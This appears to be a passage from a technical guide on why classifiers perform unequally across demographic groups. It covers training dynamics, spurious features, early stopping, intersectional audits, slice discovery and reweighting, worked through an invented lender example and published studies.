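Jain and colleagues then trained a small neural network to detect whether handwritten digits had been rotated. One group was the digits 0 to 4 and the other was 5 to 9, each with its own angle of rotation. One group had only 10% of the records, but its images were five times as bright, with brightness standing in for spread. Over 100 runs, the network did better on the bright group at first and on the other group later, as expected from the products (0.10 and 0.18). When they also rotated 30% of one group's images and 70% of the other's, an extra phase appeared at the start, in which the advantage depended on the label balance.

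The same reversal occurred on CIFAR10 when the brightest kinds of object made up 20% of the images. Changing the groups' shares had almost no effect on the curves until late in training.

The evidence from the CelebA portraits is weaker. Jain and colleagues took a network already trained on other images and trained only a new last layer. For three pairs of attributes, the group with the higher accuracy changed during training. In one of these, the network predicted whether people wore glasses, and people were grouped by whether they had bags under their eyes. Several other pairs showed no such change, and Jain and colleagues do not report how common these changes were.

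On artificial data with an offset, the favoured group changed twice during training in networks of two to five layers, by both loss and error rate. It also changed twice with Adam, a widely used training method. With a penalty on large weights, the second change did not happen, and the more varied group stayed favoured. This fits the table, where smaller weights favour the more varied group.

### Two models that disagree about spread

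When the groups have equal shares of the data, the final rule favours the more varied group. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues studied the end of training on the same kind of artificial data and found higher accuracy for the less varied group. The two results differ mostly because of the offset, the labelling rules and the measure.

In the end-of-training experiment on spread, both groups had the same labelling rule. The earlier section showed that when groups share a labelling rule, spread affects accuracy only through the offset, which gives most points in a tight cloud the same label. Jain and colleagues' final rule applies to clouds that have no offset but different labelling rules, so the classifier has to follow one group's labelling rule more closely than the other's.

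The measures also differ, because Sarao Mannelli and colleagues compared accuracies and the final rule is about squared loss. Suppose two equally large groups have spreads of 1 and 0.1 and follow the same labelling rule, with no offset. With unlimited data, the linear classifier eventually makes no errors in either group, but its final loss is 0.39 for the more varied group and 0.61 for the other.

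The choice of loss function probably matters less. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues used cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, but Jain and colleagues also used it in their deeper networks and still saw the crossings. The penalty on large weights in the end-of-training model cannot explain the disagreement either, because such a penalty helped the more varied group in Jain and colleagues' test.

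The amount of data may matter more. The end-of-training experiment used half a record per input, which in the three-phase example is just past the timescale of the first phase, when the less varied group leads. A classifier with that little data may never learn enough about the rules to leave that phase. But Sarao Mannelli and colleagues reused their records until training was complete, so the two timescales are not strictly comparable, and neither study tested this explanation by changing one setting at a time.

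One of Jain and colleagues' results also remains unexplained. In the test with deeper networks, the larger group had 70% of the records and a spread of 0.1, and the smaller had a spread of 1. The products are 0.22 and 0.30, so under the final rule the smaller group should be favoured, yet the larger, less varied group finished ahead. Jain and colleagues present this as agreeing with the rule, but it agrees better with the end-of-training study, perhaps because these data had an offset. The ImageNet results of Kaushik and colleagues, described earlier, also fit that study, since classes with more spread tended to have lower accuracy. Neither model is a sound basis for predicting which group a team's own network will favour.

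### When a misleading input comes first

The offset in the first phase is an example of a spurious feature, an input that goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. In the linear model the weights always line up with it first. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for when a spurious feature comes first in a neural network:

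βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀

βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the spurious and the true feature, and α is the share of records in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At the start of training, the true feature pushes the network's output towards the right answer for every record, at a speed proportional to β꜀. The spurious feature has a net speed of βₛ(2α − 1), because the records that disagree partly cancel those that agree. It pushes the output the right way for agreeing records and the wrong way for the rest. If the condition holds, the loss of the disagreeing records therefore rises at first while that of the others falls.

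If the true feature is half as strong as the spurious one, the condition holds once more than 75% of the records agree. At 90% agreement, the speeds are proportional to 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 for the agreeing records and 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 for the disagreeing records. If the two features are equally strong, the condition never holds. At the invented lender's eastern branch, most applicants default, so the disagreeing records would include the applicants there who repaid.

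The proof assumes an extremely wide network with separate parts for the two features, and covers only the beginning of training. Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave "strength" undefined for real data, so a team cannot calculate the condition in advance. Their evidence from a real network comes from a ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. For land birds on land, the background's contribution to the output settled much sooner than the bird's.

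They also tested the condition on a toy data set with a linear model, and report that the behaviour changed where the condition predicts. But the strengths in the theorem correspond to the squares of the input sizes they varied, so with 75% agreement the change should come when the spurious input is 1.4 times as large as the true one, not twice as large. The toy test therefore supports the general idea better than the exact formula.

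A minority group can take a long time to catch up. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a minority contributes little to the total loss, the solution for all the data lies very close to a "stereotypical" solution that fits only the majority. The total loss is almost flat near that solution, so each training step is tiny. The paper tested this by training a ResNet-18 first on the majority alone and then on everyone, using a two-class image set in which the minority made up about 3% of the records. Over 30 runs, the network needed an average of 469 epochs (passes through the data) to reach the solution for all the data, although its weights changed by only 0.6%. Teams often train for a few hundred epochs in total. The experiment deliberately started at the stereotypical solution, so ordinary training might move away from it sooner.

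### Checkpoints and early stopping

A team can measure both groups at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, without any extra training. The checkpoints should be close together at first and further apart later, for example after 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 records and so on, because the timescales in the three-phase example differ by a factor of about 500. At each checkpoint, the team should record both groups' loss and the error rate that matters for the decision. Repeating the training from different random starts shows which crossings are due to chance.

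Developers often use early stopping, ending training when the loss on held-out data stops improving. That loss is an average in which the larger group counts most. In the table above, early stopping would let training run to the end, although the smaller group's loss was lowest about 60% of the way through. Stopping at 93% would equalise the two losses at 0.56 and raise the overall loss by only 0.002, but it would not change any decisions, so the gap in error rates would stay the same.

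In *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (2025), Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues tested checkpoints of the language model Pythia-6.9b on questions about the gender of people in sentences, such as a nurse or an engineer. After about 80,000 training steps, the model became better and more confident when the right answer was "male" than when it was "female". A measure that counts only the model's top choice barely changed at that point. Stopping there would have cut the gap on their measure of confidence from 0.73 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy on a separate test of word prediction by 1.7%. But part of the gap arose because the model improved on "male", so stopping would also have given up that improvement. Patel and colleagues warn that they checked only one data set and one kind of bias, and that early stopping avoids a bias without removing its cause.

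*MultiFair* (2025) describes a classifier of eye images trained with a method that adjusts for gaps between groups. The gap in AUROC fluctuated at first and then shrank steadily, but performance on held-out data began to worsen after five or six epochs, while the gap was still shrinking. The developers stopped training early and accepted the larger gap. Some of the later shrinkage may have come from memorisation, since a model that memorises its training records has no gap on them.

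There may also be a best time to stop training in the regression model of Subramonian and colleagues, where a short training time kept the joint model from widening the gap. In other cases the timing hardly matters. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tracked models that learn to classify new tables of data. On average over 10 real tasks, the versions trained with a fairness objective had smaller gaps than the ordinary model from very early in training, and they kept that advantage. The average could still hide a task in which the order reversed.

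A team that uses checkpoints to decide when to stop training should split the held-out data, choose the checkpoint on one part and report the gap in error between groups on the other. It should also check each group's error, because an untrained model that is equally bad for every group has no gap.

The choice of checkpoint also affects how a team interprets the learning curves used to estimate variance. If the smaller group's error is still falling when training stops, some of the error that seems to come from having too few records may come from too little training. The team can test this by training longer before it pays for more data.

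## Imbalances that appear only when inputs and labels are examined together

A lender's classifier can work well for one group and badly for another even when simple tables show that the groups have equal shares of the data, the same spread in each input and the same positive rate. This can happen when the same answer on the loan form goes with repayment in one group and default in the other.

### A reversed rule behind balanced tables

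In this invented example, half of each group repaid, and half of each group answered "yes" to question Z, which asks whether the applicant works on short contracts. In the larger group, short contracts mostly mean well-paid consulting, and 90% of those who said "yes" repaid, compared with 10% of those who said "no". In the smaller group, short contracts mostly mean casual work, and 10% of those who said "yes" repaid, compared with 90% of those who said "no".

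| Invented training records | Larger group | Smaller group | Share from the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = yes, repaid | 3,600 | 100 | 97% |
| Z = yes, defaulted | 400 | 900 | 31% |
| Z = no, repaid | 400 | 900 | 31% |
| Z = no, defaulted | 3,600 | 100 | 97% |

A table of group by label shows that 50% repaid in both groups, and a table of group by Z shows 50% "yes" in both. Z looks like a useful input, since 74% of applicants who said "yes" repaid and 26% of the others did. A classifier that approves everyone who said "yes" and rejects everyone else is correct for 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller.

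Measuring accuracy by group would reveal this gap, but the balanced tables do not show its cause. If nobody recorded the group, the lender cannot see the gap either and has only an overall accuracy of 74%.

No single rule based on Z works for both groups. The lender can approve the people who said "yes", the people who said "no", everyone or no one, and under each of these rules the two groups' accuracies add up to 100%. Collecting more records from the smaller group would not change that. With equal numbers from each group, half of the applicants who said "yes" and half of those who said "no" would repay, so Z would look useless.

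Adding the group column may not help either. A logistic regression gives each input one weight, whatever the values of the other inputs. On these records it gives the group column a weight of exactly zero, because the groups repay equally often and give the same answers equally often. A team could easily conclude that group doesn't matter. The model has to let the effect of Z depend on the group. A decision tree can do this, and so can a logistic regression with an extra input that combines Z and group. Accuracy then rises to 90% in both groups.

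### A reversed rule or a rare combination

The same table can arise when both groups follow one rule. Suppose the lender also records W, whether the applicant's income covers the instalments, and in both groups everyone with W = yes repays and everyone else defaults. Z and W match for 90% of people in the larger group and 10% in the smaller group. The counts of Z, label and group are then exactly as in the table, but a classifier that learns W classifies everyone correctly without the group column.

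Such a classifier fails only if it relies on Z instead of W. This can happen when W is harder to extract from the data, or when few training records have different answers to Z and W. The bird photographs in the previous section are an example. The background doesn't change whether a bird is a land bird, but land birds over water are rare in the training data, so a network can classify most of the training photographs correctly by recognising water.

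More records of the rare combination help here because the same rule is correct for every group. In the teacher-mixture model of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, the similarity q is 1 when the groups share a rule and −1 when one group's rule is the exact reverse of the other's.

The reversal could also come from inconsistent label coding, which the lender should check first. If the branch that serves the smaller group used 1 for "defaulted" and the other branches used 1 for "repaid", the records would look just like the reversed example.

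### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, a well-known audit, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. Gender is the label in this task and skin type is the group, so darker-skinned women are one combination of group and label.

IBM's program was 87.9% accurate overall, Face++'s 90% and Microsoft's 93.7%, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*. For darker-skinned women, accuracy was 65.3%, 65.5% and just under 80%, respectively. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, notes that the programs had some gaps between men and women and between lighter and darker faces, and that the gaps grew when the audit considered gender and skin type together.

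Older test collections would have made a high error rate on darker-skinned women hard to notice. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection and 86.2% of another. If half of the remaining 13.8% in the second collection were women, a 35% error rate on them would add only 2.4 percentage points to a program's overall error. So they built a new collection, balanced by gender and skin type, from portraits of members of parliament in three European and three African countries.

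Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. They report that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 8.7% and 6.6% overall.

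*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) points out that the original audit did not investigate why the error rates differed. The quick improvement is more consistent with a shortage of certain combinations in the training data than with a reversed rule, but the companies may have changed more than their data.

### Why the search is so large

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that approves only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it approves half of the men, half of the women, half of the black applicants and half of the white applicants, but no black women or white men. An audit that checked race and gender separately would find no difference in approval rates.

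Crossing every attribute with every other soon produces too many cells. Suppose the invented lender has 30 yes/no inputs, and for each combination of answers it tests whether the two groups repay at different rates. In the next table, the answers split people evenly, half of each group repaid, and the two groups' true repayment rates are the same in every cell. The last column gives the smallest difference in repayment rates within a cell that would be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

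| Inputs combined | Cells | People per cell, smaller group | Expected false alarms at the 5% level | Difference needed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1,000 | 3 | 6 points |
| 2 | 1,740 | 500 | 87 | 10 points |
| 3 | 32,480 | 250 | 1,624 | 17 points |
| 5 | 4.6 million | 62 | 228,000 | 40 points |

The reversal of Z would stand out in the first row, because the groups' repayment rates differ by 80 points for each answer. With one recorded input, a three-way table of input, label and group is enough to show such a reversal. A pattern that involves five inputs has to be very large before the lender can tell it from chance.

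Kearns and colleagues account for small cells by multiplying a subgroup's share of the population by the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate, then limiting that product. In the example with race and gender, black women are a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 0%, compared with 50% overall, so the product is 0.125. To audit false positive rates, they do the same with the people whose label is negative.

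The weighting makes the statistics manageable, but it permits large differences in small cells. One of the lender's five-input cells in the smaller group holds 0.6% of all 10,000 records. A 40-point difference there has a weighted value of only about 0.0025, the same as a half-point difference that affects half of the population.

Computing time is the other obstacle. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is essentially the same problem as training a program to predict the classifier's decisions from people's protected attributes, such as race and gender. If a simple rule predicts the decisions better than always guessing the more common one, the people who satisfy the rule, or the people who don't, form a subgroup with an unusual approval rate. Learning theorists already knew that this kind of training is hard in the worst case, so for groups defined by combinations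 of yes/no attributes, there are data on which no algorithm can find the worst-treated subgroup in a reasonable time, given standard assumptions in complexity theory.

The same equivalence also gives a practical method, since ordinary learning algorithms often succeed on problems that are hard in the worst case. An auditor can train a model to predict the decisions and examine the rule it learns. Kearns and colleagues used fast regression algorithms in this way on data about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes. If the model fails to predict the decisions, the auditor can't conclude anything, because a better model might have succeeded.

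An audit can't check for unfairness to every possible subset of people, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it misclassified. The audit has to restrict itself to groups with a reasonably simple description.

Davidson and Ravi (2022), in *Towards Auditing Unsupervised Learning Algorithms and Human Processes For Fairness*, proved that a related search over combinations of attributes is also intractable. They argue that moving a few people from one outcome to another won't easily fix a result, because repairing one unfair combination can create another. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes experiments from 2019 in which common fairness methods often met their targets for each attribute separately but still had substantial violations for combinations of attributes.

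### Inputs that nobody recorded

All of these searches need the relevant inputs as columns in the data. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem that arises without them. In hidden stratification, a label covers several kinds of case, nobody has recorded which kind each case is, and the classifier does worse on some kinds.

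A clear example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. A radiologist who looked through a classifier's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. When researchers labelled the test images for drains, the AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The classifier did worse on untreated patients, for whom detection matters most because a collapsed lung can be fatal without treatment but is usually harmless with it.

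The ordinary test did little to reveal the problem because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. The test images came from the same public collection as the training images, so they contained the same misleading pattern in similar proportions. A larger test set from that collection would have given a more precise average but would have been no better at revealing the problem.

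Testing on photographs from another source can expose this kind of problem. *Multiaccuracy* (2018) describes a gender classifier with 98.4% accuracy on test images from CelebA, its training collection. On another collection its accuracy was 94.4%, but it misclassified 23.1% of the women and 0.7% of the men. Those rates imply that only about 22% of the second collection's photographs were of women, which is why overall accuracy stayed high.

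Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find hidden kinds of case. An expert can list the important kinds in advance and label the test set for each, but this finds only the kinds the expert thinks of. Labelling hip X-rays this way showed that a classifier recognised 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. A radiologist can instead look for patterns among the classifier's mistakes, as with the chest drains, but may overlook rare ones.

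The remaining option is to let an algorithm cluster the images. In one study, researchers grouped the positive cases by the network's internal representation and compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster had drains, so a person looking at the clusters would probably have noticed the difference. On X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, the same procedure barely separated images with metal implants (29% of one cluster and 26% of the other) or degenerative joint disease (12% and 8%).

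### Two checks when the group is recorded

A team that knows which group each record belongs to can look for a joint imbalance without listing cells. It can, for example, train the classifier on one group and test it on the other, in both directions and with equal numbers of records. For the invented lender, a classifier that uses only Z and is trained on 2,000 records from the larger group would be right about 90% of new applicants from that group and 10% of those from the smaller group. A classifier trained on the smaller group would have the opposite result. When half the people repay, a rule unrelated to repayment would be right about half the time, so an accuracy far below 50% is strong evidence of a reversal.

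A poor result on the other group does not prove that the rules differ. If W is hard to extract from the data, a classifier trained on the larger group might learn Z instead and do badly on the smaller group, even though W works for both. Complete reversals also seem uncommon. When Ceccon and colleagues deleted a whole group from the training data, which is this check run in one direction, the gap in true positive rates changed by at most 13 points.

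The other check is to predict the group from the inputs alone, and then from the inputs and the label together. If adding the label improves the prediction, the groups have different chances of a positive label at the same inputs. This works because conditional independence is symmetric, so if the group doesn't help predict the label once the inputs are known, the label doesn't help predict the group either.

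In the invented data, Z and the label each give an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting the group when used alone, but 0.90 when used together. This is because 97% of the people with Z = yes and a positive label come from the larger group, compared with 80% of all records. If the lender also has W, then Z and W already give 0.90 and the label adds nothing. The check can therefore distinguish a reversed rule from a shared one if the lender recorded the input that matters.

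The model must be able to capture interactions between its inputs. A plain logistic regression would give an AUROC of 0.5 in every one of these cases and miss the reversal. A small improvement from adding the label also does not rule out a large difference between groups. In the earlier credit score example, adding the label raises the AUROC only from 0.63 to 0.65, even though the chance of repayment at a score of 1.33 was 56% in one group and 18% in the other.

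The check also detects any difference between groups in the labels for the same inputs, whatever its cause. Wrong labels in one group or an unrecorded input that is more common in one group would raise the AUROC.

### Automatic slice discovery

When the groups are unknown, a team can use slice discovery. A slice is a set of records that have something in common, such as photographs taken at night, and on which the classifier makes unusually many errors. The usual procedure has three steps.

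1. A pretrained network converts each held-out image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists. The images must be held out because a network makes few errors on the ones it trained on.
2. An algorithm groups images that are similar and on which the classifier makes similar errors.
3. A person or a language model looks at each group and describes what its members share.

Researchers can score these algorithms only on data where they already know which slices are bad. Precision@10 is the usual score. It takes the ten images that an algorithm ranks as most typical of a slice, and counts how many belong to the known slice. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, compared their own algorithm, MCSD, with three earlier ones. MCSD links each image to its nearest neighbours and picks the subset with the highest combined score for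 errors and for links within the subset. The benchmark has three kinds of slice:

| Precision@10, in percent | Slices that break a correlation | Slices of a rare kind | Slices with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

The slices that break a correlation are the closest match to a joint input-label imbalance, because they contain the exceptions to a pairing of input and label that holds in most of the data. Both of the better algorithms did worst on these slices. Even for MCSD, more than half of the ten most typical images came from outside the known slice.

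*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a network that first predicts features that people can name, such as a bird's size or a person's hair colour, and then predicts the label from those features. The method finds the features that contribute most to the network's errors and clusters the errors by those features. Its precision@10 on four data sets was between 0.78 and 1.00, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino on the same networks. K-means, which clusters images without using information about errors, never scored above 0.21.

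This design also helps explain errors. If the predicted features are wrong, the network misread the image, as when some versions of "3" came out as "2" in a task of adding two handwritten digits. If the features are right but the label is wrong, the combination was probably rare in training. In the CelebA portraits, blond men without a big nose occurred at a rate of about 1.5%, compared with about 22% for blond women without a big nose, and the network misclassified many of these men.

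The comparison favours the new method because its list of features included the causes of the known slices, which were the background of the bird photographs, the hair colour in the portraits and the colour of the digits. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a complete and accurate list. Their results also suggest that the known slices don't fully explain the errors, since the network classified about 80% of land birds over water correctly. Many of the errors in one slice involved land birds that the network took to be medium-sized, and 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds.

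Language models can propose descriptions before any clustering. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one to hypothesize where an object detector would fail, such as "bicycle at night". A model that handles images and text then scored how well each part of an image fitted the hypothesis. They kept a hypothesis if errors became more frequent as the score rose. Precision@10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best competing method.

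The benchmark took 1,500 hours of human annotation. It is cleaner than real data because the researchers replaced the detector's output with the correct answer for every object outside the 42 known slices, so every remaining error belonged to a slice. The test for a rising error rate can also give a large slope by chance, because it takes the steepest slope over many small windows of images, some with as few as five.

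*HiBug2* (2025) reports that the field has no standard evaluation, and that studies often build their own data sets and make limited comparisons. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, and a high score on known slices does not show how many unknown slices an algorithm would miss.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion from a slice

A slice is useful only if someone can correctly describe what is wrong with it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 images and, for each, described the group on which an object detector did badly. The researchers then collected other images that fitted the description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object.

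The researchers could check 136 of the 180 descriptions. Of these, 73% were correct for slices from Domino, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for randomly chosen errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant. The three students who saw each slice all agreed on its description for only a quarter of the slices.

Slices whose images clearly belonged together were no more likely to lead to correct descriptions. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all slices from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the algorithms select errors. An algorithm can pick out 20 misclassified photographs of broccoli on a plate even though the detector recognises broccoli on most other plates.

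Medical images are a harder test because even specialists may not see what the images in a slice have in common. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applied a version of Domino to a classifier that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. To check the algorithm, the researchers first added two artificial marks, a hospital tag and a set of bright vertical lines, that usually accompanied disease in the training images. The algorithm recovered all four combinations of the marks. Analyzing only one mark missed the much larger gaps that appeared when both were considered together. The marks were deliberately strong, so the check shows that the algorithm works in an easy case.

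On the unaltered X-rays, the true positive rate ranged from 10% to 98% across the 15 slices, and from 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded data such as sex, age and the angle of the X-ray. The range across slices is wider partly because the method uses the classifier's own scores to form them, so a slice of images with high scores is almost guaranteed to have a high true positive rate. In the slice with the 98% rate, the classifier also classified nearly every healthy heart as enlarged.

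Some slices had an obvious description, such as images taken from the side or images with a pacemaker. Others did not match anything in the recorded data. Two slices of side-view images had similar profiles, but their accuracy differed by 6 points for unknown reasons.

Clustering a network's internal representations may also miss some problems. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* that training teaches a network to ignore differences in how images were taken, so its representations may not contain the difference that causes the errors. They instead clustered X-rays by how much of each image consists of broad shapes and how much of fine detail. The classifier's AUROC varied more across these clusters than across random clusters with the same sizes and label balance, in some cases almost twice as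 much.

That experiment pooled images from four collections, and the classifier had trained on only one of them, so some of the variation may come from which hospital took the image. AUROC still varied between clusters when each unfamiliar collection was clustered separately. The small groups of unusual images had a lower AUROC than the rest in several collections and a higher one in others, a mixed pattern that could easily happen by chance.

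*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter in a clinic don't always match the data developers have. A team that finds a suspicious slice should therefore write a description of it, collect new records that fit the description, including ones the classifier got right, and measure the error rate on those. If the slice's description refers to something a person can record, the team can add it as a column for a sample of records. It can then predict the group with and without the label to see whether the slice follows a different rule or is simply rare.

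## Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

A remedy for the wrong cause can leave the error gap between groups unchanged, or make one group worse off without helping the other. The table is organized by what a team may have found with the checks described so far.

| Finding | Remedy | What it changes | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's error still falls as its records increase | More records from the group | Variance | The group's error stays flat as new records arrive |
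| Error levels off at the same point for every type of model | New or more accurate inputs | Irreducible error | The floor stays put, or falls only for the other group |
| A check of the original files turns up wrong labels in one group | Corrected labels | The pattern the classifier learns | The gap persists on hand-checked test labels |
| The training data tie group to label in a way the classifier should not copy | Reweighting or resampling | How much each record counts in training | Predicted chances are too high for one group, or retrained classifiers disagree more |
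| Scores rank people well in each group, but one cut-off suits only one group | A cut-off for each group | Decisions, but not scores | One group's errors rise and nobody in the other group gains |
| The groups follow different rules | Separate or coupled classifiers | The rule that each group gets | The smaller group did better under the joint classifier |
| Some combinations of input and label are rare | Group balancing or worst-group training | Which errors the training works hardest to reduce | The worst group's accuracy on new records does not rise |

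### Records, inputs and labels

More records, new inputs and correct labels can help one group without harming the other. They also take the most time, so the order matters, and correcting labels should come before collecting records. Ceccon and colleagues combined their two experiments by flipping a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels and then either keeping that group in the training data or leaving it out. In six of the eight groupings, the gap in true positive rates was smaller when the group was left out. Most of these differences were within the variation between runs, and only the one for marital status in Adult (13 points, with a standard deviation of 6) was clearly larger. These results support checking labels first, but they don't justify leaving a group out.

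When nobody can correct the labels, weakening the proxies for the group limits the harm from wrong labels. Ceccon and colleagues removed inputs one at a time, starting with the one most closely correlated with the group. After each removal, the same share of flipped labels widened the gap between groups less, especially in the Adult dataset, where the proxies were strong. But if a proxy also carries real information about the label, removing it raises everyone's error.

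New inputs can widen the gap in error rates between groups even when they reduce errors in both. Suppose a lender buys credit-bureau files that cover 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller. Both groups' errors may fall, but the larger group's will probably fall further. Before paying for an input, the lender should check how many people in each group have it.

### Weights that make group and label independent

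Reweighting leaves the records alone and changes how much each one counts in training. In a widely used version, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012, the weight of a record is

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. For the lender with positive rates of 40% and 10%, the overall positive rate is 34%, so the larger group's repayers get a weight of 0.8 × 0.34 / 0.32 = 0.85.

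| Invented training set | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group, repaid | 3,200 | 0.85 | 2,720 |
| Larger group, defaulted | 4,800 | 1.10 | 5,280 |
| Smaller group, repaid | 200 | 3.40 | 680 |
| Smaller group, defaulted | 1,800 | 0.73 | 1,320 |

After weighting, each group keeps its share of the total and has a positive rate of 34%. Resampling has the same effect by drawing records with probabilities in proportion to these weights. Neither method adds information, because the weighted count of 680 repayers still comes from 200 people.

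The effect of the weights depends on whether the classifier can recognise the group. If the lender uses only the credit score, the weights change nothing, because the best cut-off was already 1.33 for everyone. If it also uses the branch or the group, the weights remove the reason to treat applicants differently, so the cut-off becomes 1.33 for everyone. The gap in true positive rates then falls to zero, from 14 points with the branch or 33 points with the group.

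If only 10% of the smaller group actually repay, this gives that group an error of 10.8% instead of 7.0%, as any shared cut-off would. The classifier also assigns a 50% chance of repayment to people in the smaller group whose real chance is 18%.

The weights make more sense if the 10% is wrong. Suppose 40% of the smaller group really repay, but the lender wrongly recorded a random three quarters of them as defaulters. A classifier with the group column and no weights would approve nobody from the smaller group. With the weights, its cut-off for that group would be 1.65, and it would approve 64% of the group's real repayers, compared with 79% if the labels were corrected. Reweighting recovers much of the loss, but the mislabelled repayers still count as defaulters.

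The weights have no effect when the input is Z, which indicates repayment in one group and default in the other. Half of each group repaid, so every weight is 1 (0.8 × 0.5/0.4 for the larger group and 0.2 × 0.5/0.1 for the smaller). Weighting the groups equally instead, with 0.625 for each record from the larger group and 2.5 for each from the smaller, has the same effect as collecting equal numbers from each, and leaves Z no better than chance for either group.

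### Tests of weights on small, skewed and mislabelled data

Zhioua and colleagues tried these weights on their data with positive rates of 90% and 10%. The gaps shrank towards zero with large training sets but much less with small ones, probably because small samples contain so few positive records from the disadvantaged group. A sample of 20 records, half from each group, has on average one such record, with a weight of 5, so the classifier learns about that group's positives from one person. About a third of these samples have no such record to weight.

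Weighting kept the gap near zero as the groups' shares varied, even when one group had almost no records, although the gap without weighting was already smallest in that case.

Their other remedy, a constrained learner based on the auditing work of Kearns and colleagues, adds fairness constraints to the training objective. It also needed a large training set, and when one group was very scarce it widened the gap. One possible reason is that the constraint depends on the scarce group's error rate, which cannot be estimated precisely from a handful of records. Zhioua and colleagues say that common remedies fail when a group is underrepresented. Their results support this more strongly for the constrained learner than for the weights.

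In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) ran a larger comparison of nine fairness methods, using four standard data sets and one synthetic one. They damaged the training data in 110 ways and left the test data intact. In 100 of these, they deleted 0% to 90% of the disadvantaged group's positive records and 0% to 90% of its negative records, in every combination. In the other ten, they flipped up to 90% of the group's positive labels. They repeated everything five times.

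Many of the methods became less accurate and less fair as the damage grew. Three stayed stable: the weights above, an adaptive version that adjusts them during training, and exponentiated gradient, which trains a series of classifiers and picks one at random for each decision. The last two had smaller gaps than the simple weights. A version of exponentiated gradient without the random choice was very unstable. Logistic regression with no fairness method was often fairer than many of the methods designed to be fair.

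A stable method gives similar results however damaged the data are, which is useful to a team that doesn't know the extent of the damage. But those results may be consistently unfair. Random choice also means that two applicants with identical inputs can get different decisions, which a lender would have to explain to them.

The paper supports the weights with a theorem that the weighted loss on the damaged data lies between α²/4 and 4/α times the ordinary loss on the undamaged data. Here α is the size of the smallest combination of group and label divided by the size of the largest. For the lender in the table, α is 200/4,800, or 1/24, so the weighted loss could be anything from 1/2,304 of the ordinary loss to 96 times as much. Because this range is so wide, the experiments are much better evidence for the weights than the theorem is.

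### When positives are rare as well

Balancing the groups can be useless if the labels are even less balanced. In *Fair for a few*, Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) studied a million artificial bank records, modelled on real ones. Of these, 1.1% were fraudulent and 4.3% belonged to people aged 50 or over. The researchers drew training sets with equal numbers of younger and older people but kept fraud at 1.1%. Logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine then labelled every record honest. The models were 99% accurate and showed no gap between the groups because they detected no fraud in either.

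When the researchers balanced the labels, the classifiers caught about three quarters of the fraud, and the paper reports that around 77% of the people the classifiers flagged were fraudulent. The 77% figure is possible only on a test set with about as many fraudulent cases as honest ones. With fraud at 1.1%, fewer than 4% of the flagged people would be fraudulent.

Yalcin and colleagues then searched for the mix that would best combine good fraud detection with an equal share of flagged people in both age groups. They tried 1,331 combinations, varying the balance of groups, the balance of labels and the difference between the groups' fraud rates in steps of 0.1, and then refined the search around the best five. The next table gives the ratio of the flagged shares (older to younger) for the refined settings, first on a test sample from the search and then on 100,000 other records.

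| Classifier | Ratio, small test sample | Ratio, 100,000 records |
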